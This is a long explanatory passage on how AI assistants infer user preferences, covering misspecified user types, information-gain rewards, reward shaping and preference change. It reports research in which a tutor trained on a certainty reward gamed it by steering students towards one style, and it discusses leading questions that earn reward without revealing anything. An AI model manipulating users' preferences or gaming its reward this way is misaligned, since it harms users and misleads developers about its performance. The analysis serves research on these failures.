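All three versions fit the data perfectly. More students would make the 2.21 more precise but would not help to choose between the rows. That choice is a normative assumption, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Laidlaw and Dragan avoid the problem by taking the person's goal as known, which is reasonable in a game about making soup but not possible when the assistant is trying to learn the goal.

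### Would attention be enough?

Inattention is a simpler explanation, and it clearly accounts for some of the cases. One rater gave 91 out of 100 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, which nobody who had read the reply would do. Inattention could also explain the scores for "Hello", since few people would think hard about how to rate a greeting. For training, it matters little whether those scores came from carelessness or from having no opinion, because either way they contain no information about what the person values.

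Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it depends on the content. The table of paired requests offers some support, because large differences were four or five times as common for the app and the reactor as for the bank. Careless raters should have been inconsistent on all three, although it takes very little attention to see that a question about an executive's degree is harmless. The raters' age, education, politics and other characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, while the theme explained more than differences between raters did. A few identifiable bad raters are therefore unlikely to have caused the problem, but themes may also differ because some contain a wider range of requests.

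A better test would ask people to rate the same wording twice and a different wording once, and pay some of them to take care. Random slips should be as common when the wording stays the same as when it changes, and rarer among people paid to take care. Wording effects should remain even among those people. The test would still miss raters who are consistent but interpret the question differently from one another. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can repeat their own scores every time, but averaging them would combine answers to two different questions.

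When collecting ratings, it is fairly cheap to repeat questions. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't just give the score they remember. An assistant can't do this in a short chat, so its developers would have to run a separate study to measure how often people contradict themselves, and then assume that the user is similar to its participants.

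## What happens when a user fits none of the assumed types?

Even with a perfect model of people's errors, the tutor would recognize only two kinds of student, hands-on learners and lecture learners. Suppose a student who learns best by reading agrees to 60% of the tutor's proposals, each for a different activity. The tutor assumes that hands-on learners agree 90% of the time and lecture learners 20%, so this student matches neither type. But the probabilities of the two types must add up to one, so the tutor can only become more certain of one or the other.

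### The nearest wrong type

A "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "hands-on" by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, and a "no" multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. In natural logarithms, these are steps of +1.50 and −2.08 nats. For a student who says yes 60% of the time, the average step is

(0.6 × 1.50) − (0.4 × 2.08) ≈ 0.07 nats

The average is positive, so over a long series of answers the tutor's belief drifts towards "hands-on".

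The general rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some developers also use to measure how far a belief has moved. Here it measures how badly a type predicts the user's answers. If p(y) is the real probability of answer y, the divergence for type u is

D(u) = Σ p(y) × ln [ p(y) ÷ P(y | u) ]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero if the type predicts the user perfectly, and large if the user often gives answers that the type makes very unlikely. For this student it is 0.31 nats for "hands-on" and 0.38 for "lecture", and the difference between them is the drift of 0.07. The type with the smallest divergence isn't always the one with the closest percentage. A student who agreed 57% of the time would drift towards "lecture", although 57 is closer to 90 than to 20, because a refusal is such strong evidence against "hands-on".

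*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the belief ends up confined to the types with the smallest divergence. Only the true type remains if the model is correct, but several may remain if it is wrong, and the belief may never settle among them. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that, again under certain conditions, the belief also concentrates near the types with the smallest divergence when there are infinitely many types.

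In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to simulated data with a model that wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. A simple and nearly ideal curve was available, but Bayesian updating shifted belief towards increasingly complicated ones. Up to about 100 data points, the average squared error was roughly three times that of the best available curve. An assistant with a long and flexible list of types therefore can't count on finding even the type nearest to the user in a reasonable time.

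### Confident after fifty answers

Out of 50 proposals, our student will typically accept 30, which brings the tutor's belief in "hands-on" to 97%. But a few answers either way make an enormous difference:

| Times the student says yes | How often this happens | Belief in "hands-on" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 56% | 97% or higher |
| 29 | 11% | 49% |
| 28 or fewer | 33% | Below 3% |

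The tutor ends up assigning more than 95% probability to one type in 89% of cases, and in a third of cases that type is "lecture". Extra answers correct this very slowly. Even after 1,000, about one such student in ten would still look more like a lecture learner. With a genuine hands-on learner, the tutor usually passes 95% after only two answers.

Grünwald and van Ommen give a similar example in which one type says yes 20% of the time and the other 80%. The real rate is 50%, so both types are equally wrong. However many answers come in, there is at least a 32% chance that the belief strongly favours one of them. After 100 answers, "strongly" means odds of more than 32 to 1.

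The measured information gain does not reveal that a student fits none of the assumed types. Before the first question, the tutor expects to gain 0.40 bits. The student who prefers reading provides 0.39 bits on average, more than the 0.33 bits from a hands-on learner. Over 50 answers, the tutor's uncertainty falls by an average of 0.85 bits from its initial one bit. A developer who monitored only these figures would conclude that the questions were working well.

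A grounded reward wouldn't help either, because the developer would need to know which of the two types is correct, but neither type is correct. The problem never arises when developers train an assistant on simulated users drawn from its own list of types.

### Choosing questions with the wrong model

So far the tutor has asked only one kind of question. If it can choose its questions, its choices affect which type comes out nearest. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows this for learners who choose their own actions. A type's overall divergence is the average of its divergences on each question, weighted by how often the tutor asks that question.

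Suppose the tutor can also ask "Shall I explain it first?", and the probabilities of a "yes" are as follows:

| | "Shall we try an activity?" | "Shall I explain it first?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on learner | 90% | 30% |
| Lecture learner | 20% | 80% |
| This student | 60% | 70% |
| Divergence for "hands-on" | 0.31 nats | 0.34 nats |
| Divergence for "lecture" | 0.38 nats | 0.03 nats |
| Expected information gain at even odds | 0.40 bits | 0.19 bits |

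If the tutor asked both questions equally often, "lecture" would be clearly nearer, with an average divergence of 0.21 nats against 0.33 for "hands-on". It would also predict the student's answers about explanations almost perfectly. But the question about activities has the higher expected information gain, whatever the tutor currently believes. A tutor that always picks the most informative question will therefore ask only about activities, where "hands-on" is slightly nearer. It will never ask the question about explanations, which would have shown that "lecture" is the better description.

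Expected information gain measures how well a question separates the listed types from each other, assuming one of them is right, not how well any of them fits the user. Each answer also changes the learner's belief about the user's type, which changes the next question. Esponda and colleagues show that the learner's choices may never settle, and in some of their examples even the proportions of the different choices keep changing.

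### Designs that allow for a wrong model

Statisticians who plan experiments have the same problem, and recent work offers several remedies. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break a model's average squared prediction error into three parts:

error = (best − truth)² + (fitted − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (fitted − best)

Here "best" is the prediction of the best model on the list, "fitted" is the prediction of the model learned from the data, and each term is an average over the situations where people will use the model. More data can't reduce the first term. The last term can be positive or negative, so errors from having too little data can either add to the errors from using the wrong list or partly cancel them.

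In one experiment, Tang and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from a curve. The most informative places to measure a straight line are usually its two ends, but a line through the ends of a curve misses the middle. They multiplied the expected information gain by a factor for how well the chosen points represent later use, and by another that favours points where the two kinds of error are likely to offset each other. Their method had the lowest prediction error in this experiment and in two others, on locating a signal's source and on drug concentrations. In the signal experiment, the standard method's error rose slightly as it collected more data.

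Another approach is to learn less from each answer. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that the standard method relies on its model twice, to choose the question and to interpret the answer. They adjust both steps. In the simplest version, the update becomes

b′(u) ∝ P(y | u, q)^ω × b(u)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and ω is a learning rate. At 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at 0 the belief never changes. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, arrive at the same formula from a different starting point, a game in which an opponent distorts the answers as harmfully as possible within a fixed budget.

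In one experiment by Barlas and colleagues that is close to preference inference, a program had to learn an agent's preferences by asking it to choose a basket of goods from each of ten pairs. With a learning rate of 0.6, the program's error was low whether or not its model of the answers was correct. But in their drug experiment, the cautious new method learned more slowly than the standard one when the model was correct. They also tested the method of Tang and colleagues in that experiment, with corrupted data and with a wrong assumption about noise, and its error was so high that they left it off their main graph. The two groups studied different kinds of misspecification, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

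A lower learning rate would reduce the tutor's overconfidence but wouldn't change the conclusion. With a rate of 0.4 and 30 acceptances out of 50, the tutor's belief in "hands-on" would be 80% instead of 97%. A genuine hands-on learner would then have to say yes five times in a row, instead of twice, before that belief reached 95%. In a chat of five questions, that is a long delay for protection against users who may be rare.

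### Preferences that depend on the situation

A student could also accept 60% of the activities without having an unusual learning style. A student who is a typical hands-on learner in four of seven subjects and a typical lecture learner in the other three would accept (4 × 90% + 3 × 20%) ÷ 7 = 60% of them. The tutor's list includes both types but no mix of the two, because the tutor assumes that each student has the same type in every subject.

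Kim and colleagues built the CUPID benchmark to test whether language models can handle preferences like these. Each of its 756 histories contains eight conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasize classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, but computational methods when writing with Dr. Park, who favours them. The user mentions the colleague in the request but only hints at the preference through feedback on the assistant's drafts. The model has to work out which preference applies to the new request.

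The benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of user history. Basic histories include at least one earlier conversation with the same context and preference as the new request. Contrasting histories also include the opposite preference in a different context, and changing histories include an older, opposite preference in the same context. The scores below combine the share of the model's inferred details that were correct with the share of the user's real details that the model found.

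| Model | Basic | Contrasting | Changing | All | Given only the relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 52.5 |

These models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The gap between the last two columns is more informative than the scores, because it shows how much worse the models did without knowing which conversations mattered. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% of the errors came from applying a preference from the wrong context. The models could act on a preference once they had it. When Kim and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 the user's preference outright, the average rating of its responses rose from 7.7 to 9.7 out of 10.

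Most models did best on the changing histories, which Kim and colleagues had expected to be difficult. This is probably because the models gave more weight to recent conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones in these histories. Favoring recent conversations works when a preference has changed, but fails when the preference depends on context. If the researcher wrote with Dr. Park yesterday and with Dr. Chen last month, the older conversation is the better guide to the next draft with Dr. Chen. An assistant therefore has to determine why a user's answers differ before deciding how much weight to give each one.

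CUPID is simpler than real use because each conversation has exactly one relevant feature of the context, and the user names it in the request. Real users may not mention that they are tired, in a hurry or writing for a difficult colleague, and may not know that this affects what they want. The simulated users also have a definite preference from the start of each conversation, even in the changing histories, so the benchmark doesn't test how models handle undecided users.

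### Atypical users whom nobody asks

Users can be badly served even when their type is on the list. *When to Ask a Question* analyses an assistant that must make n yes/no decisions for a user, such as which activities to put in a holiday plan. Most users belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority with the opposite tastes, though anyone may differ from their group on a particular decision. The assistant can ask about k of the decisions and must guess the rest. The user's benefit is

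n − k − (number of wrong guesses)

so answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are six decisions, 90% of travellers belong to the majority, and each traveller differs from their group's taste on 5% of decisions. An assistant that asks nothing will give everyone the majority's plan. If it asks one question, it can guess the traveller's group from the answer.

| | Ask nothing | Ask one question |
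|---|---|---|
| Majority traveller | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Minority traveller | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Average over all travellers | 5.2 | 4.5 |

Asking the question gains a minority traveller 4.2 points and loses a majority traveller 1.2, but there are nine times as many majority travellers. An assistant that maximizes the average benefit will therefore ask nothing, and minority travellers will get a plan that is wrong on nearly every decision. The harm comes from that objective, because the assistant's list of types is complete here, its probabilities are correct and its users answer truthfully.

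The researchers then gave more weight to users who do badly, using a parameter γ that is zero for a simple average and rises with aversion to inequality. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and subtracting 0.3 points for each question. Four questions gave the highest average benefit but considerable inequality, because the guesses favoured common tastes. With γ at 5, the best number of questions rose to nine, and at 10 it was best to ask about all ten kinds.

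More concern for fairness doesn't always mean asking more questions, though. In one version of the theoretical model, with 25 decisions and two groups of equal size, the best number of questions rose from four to six, then fell to two as γ increased. Questions also burden the worst-off users. When γ is high, the assistant can do better by mixing the two groups' tastes in one plan, so that fewer people get a plan that is entirely wrong for them.

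### A type for everyone else

The simplest repair is to add a "none of these" type. Like any other type, it needs an answer model, and a natural choice is a user who says yes half the time. Suppose the tutor gives this type a starting probability of 10% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. If the student who prefers reading says yes to three of the first five activities, the probability of "none of these" rises to 36%. It reaches 73% after six yeses out of ten, and 98% after twelve out of twenty. The extra type has little effect on users who do fit an assumed type, since a student who says yes five times in a row still gets a 99% probability of "hands-on".

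The extra type would prevent much of the false confidence, but it wouldn't tell the tutor how to teach the student. The tutor would still have to ask an open question, such as what kind of lesson the student has enjoyed before. The extra type also doesn't help with students who answer like a listed type for other reasons. A student who accepts 90% of activities because they are a break from work will look exactly like a hands-on learner.

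The tutor could instead allow any rate of agreement between 20% and 90%. Its belief would then settle near the correct rate of 60%. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the same change solves the problem in their yes/no example. It may not be enough for complicated models. To be sure of learning as fast as it would with a correct model, the tutor would need to add every mixture of the types already on its list, which is rarely practical. One such mixture is a student who is hands-on in four subjects out of seven.

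Types written in ordinary language can easily describe such a student as someone who "likes activities in science but prefers an explanation in history". They also let an assistant add a new type during a conversation. But an assistant that can express a description may not think of it. The preferences in CUPID are all written in ordinary language, and even when given only the relevant conversations, no model got more than 70% of its inferred details right. A longer list also makes it more likely that some wrong types will fit a few answers by luck. Five yes/no questions have only 32 possible sets of answers, so a language model that proposes hundreds of descriptions will find many that fit a user's answers equally well.

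### Checking the next answer

Whatever list an assistant uses, it can test the list by predicting each answer before the user gives it. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, describe the predictive distribution that statisticians use for such checks. For the tutor, the probability that the next answer will be "yes" is

P(yes) = Σᵤ b(u) × P(yes | u)

With a 97% belief in "hands-on", the tutor predicts a "yes" with 88% probability, but the student says yes only 60% of the time. We can score these predictions by their surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the tutor gave to the actual answer. The tutor's average surprise would be 1.33 bits per answer, compared with 0.47 for a learner who really is hands-on. Giving "yes" and "no" a 50% chance each time would score 1 bit, so the tutor's predictions for this student are worse than chance. A running average of surprise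 would reveal this problem, which the information gain didn't show.

The check needs more answers than most conversations provide. A hands-on learner will say yes three times or fewer out of five about 8% of the time, and a lecture learner will say yes three times or more about 6% of the time, so three out of five is unusual for either type but doesn't prove that the student is neither. Six out of ten is much stronger evidence, since a hands-on learner will say yes six times or fewer only 1.3% of the time, and a lecture learner six times or more only 0.6% of the time. Developers can do better by pooling many conversations and checking whether users say yes about 88% of the time when the assistant predicts 88%. They should also do this separately for different kinds of user and request, since overconfidence about one group can cancel out underconfidence about another.

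Good predictions are still only evidence about what users will say. The prices people asked for listening to unpleasant sounds were consistent with each other even though they depended on an arbitrary starting number, so they would have passed this check too.

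## What does an information-gain reward encourage when preferences can be shaped?

An assistant can become more certain about a user by learning what the user wants or by making the user easier to predict. A tutor that talks every student into hands-on lessons will soon predict their answers well, and a reward for reducing uncertainty will encourage this persuasion.

The standard calculation can't distinguish between discovering a preference and changing it. Suppose one student has always preferred hands-on lessons, while another preferred lectures until the tutor's first question changed their mind. From then on, both accept 90% of the activities the tutor proposes. If their transcripts are identical, the tutor forms the same belief about each student and earns the same reward. The students differ only in whether the tutor changed their type, which the model assumes is fixed.

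### A question that everyone agrees with

The tutor may be able to earn the reward without changing the student. Suppose it stops asking whether the student would like to try an activity and asks "You'd enjoy trying this yourself, wouldn't you?" If 90% of students say yes to this whatever their type, the answer contains no information about how they learn. But a tutor that still assumes the probability of a yes is 0.9 for hands-on students and 0.2 for others raises its belief in "hands-on" from 0.5 to 0.82 after one yes and 0.95 after a second. Its measured entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.27, so it records a gain of about 0.73 bits.

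Whether training favours the leading question depends on how reliably students agree with it. The table shows the average fall in measured entropy, assuming the two types are equally common and the answers are independent of each other.

| Number of answers | Plain question | Leading question, 90% agree | Leading question, everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 bits | 0.33 bits | 0.32 bits |
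| Two | 0.61 bits | 0.61 bits | 0.73 bits |
| Three | 0.75 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.91 bits |

If 90% of students agree with the leading question, the tutor gets about as much reward for asking it as for asking the plain one, so it has little reason to avoid it. If everyone agrees, the tutor gets more reward for the leading question from the second answer onwards, because the answers never contradict each other. Some students give mixed answers to the plain question, which leaves the tutor uncertain.

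A better classifier could close this loophole by recognizing leading questions and giving the answers less weight, but that would not help if the question had changed the student's preference. A student who now prefers activities is telling the truth when they say so, and the tutor is right to be confident about what they want. If every student ends the conversation with the same preference, there is no uncertainty left about their final type, even if the tutor never learned anything about their initial type.

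A single neutral question usually has little effect on what people do later. But training samples many phrasings and reinforces those that raise the reward, so a trained assistant may learn to ask questions that affect people more than the average neutral question does.

### A tutor that suited only one kind of student

Wan and colleagues trained one tutor with an extra reward that depended on how certain the classifier was after each turn, regardless of whether the classifier was right. Gemini compared this tutor's conversations with those of the other tutors and judged which adapted better to the student's assigned style. The table shows how often the certainty-trained tutor won.

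| Compared with a tutor trained on | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer hands-on activities |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward (baseline) | 0.5% | 96% |
| Accuracy after each turn | 0% | 90% |
| Gain in accuracy | 2% | 97.5% |
| Gain in log-accuracy | 0% | 88.5% |
| Information gain (divergence) | 4.5% | 76% |

Averaged over both kinds of student, this tutor won 48.25% of its comparisons with the baseline, which looks like an ordinary tie. These figures are from before the paper's win rates were revised, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact values.

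In a sample conversation, the student says they love stories and games. The tutor answers "Perfect!", adds that it prefers hands-on learning "too", and suggests building experiments. The student then says, "I learn best when I can actually do things," and later calls the class the best ever. Wan and colleagues attribute the result to "controlling behavior", in which the tutor steers the conversation so that the classifier assigns the student to one particular type, and to the main reward, which did not depend on the student's style and so did not penalize the tutor for ignoring it.

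This explanation fits the mathematics, because entropy is the same whether the classifier gives "hands-on" a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. The tutor can therefore earn the full reward by pushing every student towards whichever end is easier to reach. The reward had a second weakness, which is that it depended on the level of certainty after each turn and not on the change. The researchers report no results for the differential version. However, the tutor rewarded for its level of accuracy had the same second weakness and still beat the baseline with both kinds of student (66.5% and 59.5%). The lopsided results are therefore more likely to come from the missing link to the student's true style. The divergence reward, which also ignores the true style, produced a milder imbalance.

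A general check of quality would have missed the problem. When Gemini judged the conversations without being told the student's style, the certainty-trained tutor beat every other tutor, even for students who preferred stories, with win rates between 65% and 87%. The conversations were lively and the students sounded pleased.

The simulated student drifted from its assigned style despite instructions to keep to it. We can't tell from the transcript whether a real student would have come to prefer experiments or just gone along with the tutor. The tutor would have earned the same reward in both cases.

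### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers have deliberately changed how real people answer to fit an algorithm's assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Most algorithms assume that people tend to favour the clip in which the vehicle scores more points. Another model assumes that people favour the clip with better decisions, even if those decisions haven't raised the score yet.

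Showing people the relevant numbers brought their answers close to whichever model the researchers had chosen, and so did training them to follow that model. Changing just the wording of the question had a significant effect only for some models and settings. In a follow-up, the training for one of the models did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring.

The researchers wanted to improve the data. Because the game's scoring stayed fixed, they could influence how people expressed a goal without changing the goal, and they could check whether an algorithm had learned it correctly. A user who is still deciding what they want has no such fixed score, and making their answers fit the model could change what they end up wanting.

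### Why it helps to know the right answer

The tutor receives a grounded reward only when the classifier's prediction moves towards the student's true type. To show the difference, we apply three rewards to one plain question and one leading question, again with 90% agreement and equal numbers of both types.

| Average reward for one question | Plain question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | +0.40 bits | +0.33 bits |
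| Gain in accuracy | +0.25 | 0 |
| Gain in log-accuracy | +0.40 bits | −0.40 bits |

The leading question moves the belief towards "hands-on" for nearly everyone. This is right for half the students and wrong for the other half, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. With log-accuracy, a confident mistake lowers the reward more than an equally confident correct guess raises it, so the leading question reduces the average reward.

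Plain accuracy protects less well against leading questions when one type of student is more common. Suppose 80% of students are hands-on learners and the tutor starts with a belief of 0.8 that a student is one. The leading question earns an average of +0.05 in accuracy, even though it reveals nothing, because pushing the belief towards the majority is usually right. Under log-accuracy, it loses about 0.24 bits. The plain question still earns more under both rewards, but log-accuracy is the safer choice for a developer worried about overconfidence.

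Both rewards need a known true type, which exists only in simulation, so developers would need a substitute for conversations with real users. They could ask the user at the end whether the assistant had understood them. But the student in the sample conversation was praising the experiments by the end and would probably have said yes, so the tutor would have earned a reward for persuading them.

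The developers could instead ask students what they prefer before the conversation starts. That would stop the tutor from earning a reward by changing a student's answer, but it would also penalize the tutor for recognizing that a student's preference had changed. If a student had no preference at the start, there would be no accurate answer to record.

### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Wan and colleagues support their differential rewards with a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Klassen (2016), in a lecture of the same title, illustrates the problem with a 1998 experiment in which researchers were teaching a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded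 it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

The solution is to give each situation a score, called its potential, and to pay only for changes in that score. For a tutor whose belief moves from bₜ to bₜ₊₁, the extra reward is

F = γ × Φ(bₜ₊₁) − Φ(bₜ)

Here Φ is the potential, and γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A bicycle that returns to its starting point now loses whatever it gained on the way out. Over a conversation of N turns, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave

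total extra reward = γᴺ × Φ(b_N) − Φ(b₀)

The tutor can't affect Φ(b₀), the potential of its initial belief. If γ is below 1, the potential is bounded and the conversation never ends, the other term shrinks to zero. Every policy then gets the same total extra reward, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

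*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to beliefs about things a program can't observe. One of its suggested potentials measures how certain the belief is. Wan and colleagues build on this result. The result covers their rewards for gain in accuracy, gain in log-accuracy and reduction in entropy if the formulas include the discount, but not rewards for the level of accuracy or certainty, or the divergence reward.

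The theorem applies to both grounded and ungrounded rewards. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct, so it covers a potential that measures confidence in the wrong type as well as one that measures accuracy.

### Short conversations weaken the guarantee

Conversations end, usually after a few turns, so the term γᴺ × Φ(b_N) remains. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can change which behaviour is best. In his example, a program can finish in one of two places. The first is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000, while the second is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the program gets 1,000 for finishing in the first place and 110 for finishing in the second. Grześ notes that Eck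 and colleagues' guarantee for beliefs likewise holds only as the horizon approaches infinity.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, so that the last step cancels any accumulated extra reward. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a way to convert other extra rewards, including curiosity rewards, into a form that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that such methods in effect subtract all the program's curiosity rewards at the last step. A tutor trained this way would get early feedback on its questions but no lasting benefit from being certain.

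Wan and colleagues define their rewards without this final subtraction, and in the tutoring task they multiply the extra reward by nine. Without discounting, a tutor that raises the classifier's probability for the correct style from 0.5 to 0.95 therefore earns and keeps 9 × 0.45, or about 4 points.

This may have helped the tutor to personalize. The task's main reward ignored the student's style, so if the extra reward had left the best behaviour unchanged, a fully trained tutor would have had no reason to adapt. The improvement in personalization probably came from the reward left over at the end, or from training that stopped before it reached the best behaviour. The leftover amount encourages the tutor to identify the student's style when the extra reward is for accuracy, but a differential entropy reward would encourage it to end the conversation certain of one style, no matter which.

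### When the main reward favours influence

Even when the theorem's guarantee holds exactly, it preserves only the behaviour that was already best under the main reward. Suppose the tutor has excellent experiments and mediocre stories, and its main reward is the student's rating of the lesson. A student who prefers stories would rate a story lesson 7 out of 10, but would rate an experiment 9 if the tutor first persuaded them to prefer experiments. Persuasion is already the best strategy, and an extra reward that satisfies the theorem leaves it 2 points ahead. The extra reward may even help the tutor discover this strategy sooner, because the tutor would earn some of it as soon as the student's answers became more predictable.

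It isn't obvious that this would be wrong, since the student enjoyed the lesson and teachers are supposed to introduce students to new things. To decide, we have to choose whether the student's old preference or their new one should count. Carroll and colleagues studied this choice using a version of the decision process in which preferences can change.

They call it a dynamic reward Markov decision process. As well as the ordinary state sₜ, it includes a "cognitive state" θₜ, which covers everything that affects how a person judges what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action affects both:

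P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so we can ask how a person would judge the same event before the conversation, now, and after the assistant has changed their mind.

In one example, a system can either show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and scores being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each one at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. The table compares five steps of conspiracy theories with five steps of doing nothing, which is valued at zero.

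| Whose judgement counts | Conspiracy theories at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = +500 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 0 |

The system's behaviour and Bob's reactions are the same in every row, so more data about Bob would not settle which row to use. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best under every reward function Bob could come to have.

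The researchers argue that treating Bob's preferences as part of the state, with a single reward function that depends on them, either amounts to choosing the first row or leaves the choice open. Similarly, if a developer added a rule for how each question changes the student's type, the tutor could predict its influence on students, but the rule wouldn't specify which of their preferences to serve.

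We can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad, either. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. If the system instead offered Bob piano lessons, which he dreaded at first and then loved, many people would want it to go ahead.

### Eight answers and their problems

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should satisfy.

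| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It can be worth changing people early to collect higher rewards later |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | It can trap people in their early views |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It can still favour unwanted influence, and it rules out helping people's preferences improve further |
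| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still change the person |
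| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

They argue that common training methods already resemble some of these. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time are close to the real-time version, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is close to the final version, because people judge a response after reading it. If the response flattered or misled them, that affects their judgement.

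Using people's initial preferences gives the system no reason to make later preferences easier to satisfy. However, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system recorded his preferences, it would keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. Initial preferences can also lead the system to change a person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being a poet. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him one even though he was unhappy.

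Stopping the system from planning ahead isn't enough either. Shorter planning removes some incentives. For example, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist benefits the system only from the third step, so a system that looks one step ahead wouldn't do it. But the same system would choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid the clickbait. The researchers also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system maximizing real-time reward over a long enough period will always change people's preferences if the change would raise their long-run average reward.

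The most cautious option is the researchers' own. ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, requires the system's behaviour π to be at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have:

expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ

From the behaviours that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one θ without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because his original self objects to any influence. A tutor would face the same problem if a student who prefers stories would find a five-minute experiment slightly worse than no lesson. The tutor couldn't propose the experiment, however much the student might come to enjoy experiments.

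These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users, because they are tiny worlds with numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose. The researchers also assume that the system already knows everyone's possible preferences and how its actions change them. This strengthens their main conclusion, because the problem of choosing an objective remains even with perfect information. They also assume that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. For an assistant, doing nothing is hard to define, since a user who gets no reply may ask a friend, search the web or give up, and each of these could change their preferences too. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

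### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD is too conservative, and that assistants will influence preferences whatever their designers do. They say that doing nothing always satisfies the criterion. Doing nothing does always meet the requirement to be at least as good as doing nothing, but ParetoUD's second step rejects it whenever another behaviour is better by one reward function and no worse by the rest. Such behaviours may be rare, so their concern that ParetoUD is too conservative in practice remains.

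They propose that the system should maximize an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change the person. One limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. If D_coh measures the conflict at each turn, the total must stay below a threshold:

Σₜ γᵗ × D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

Another limits how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back on the whole interaction from their final state. Their model also separates what the system does from how it presents information and asks questions. The tutor's plain and leading questions could count as two presentations of the same action, proposing that the student try an activity. Developers could then set rules for the presentation without forbidding the proposal.

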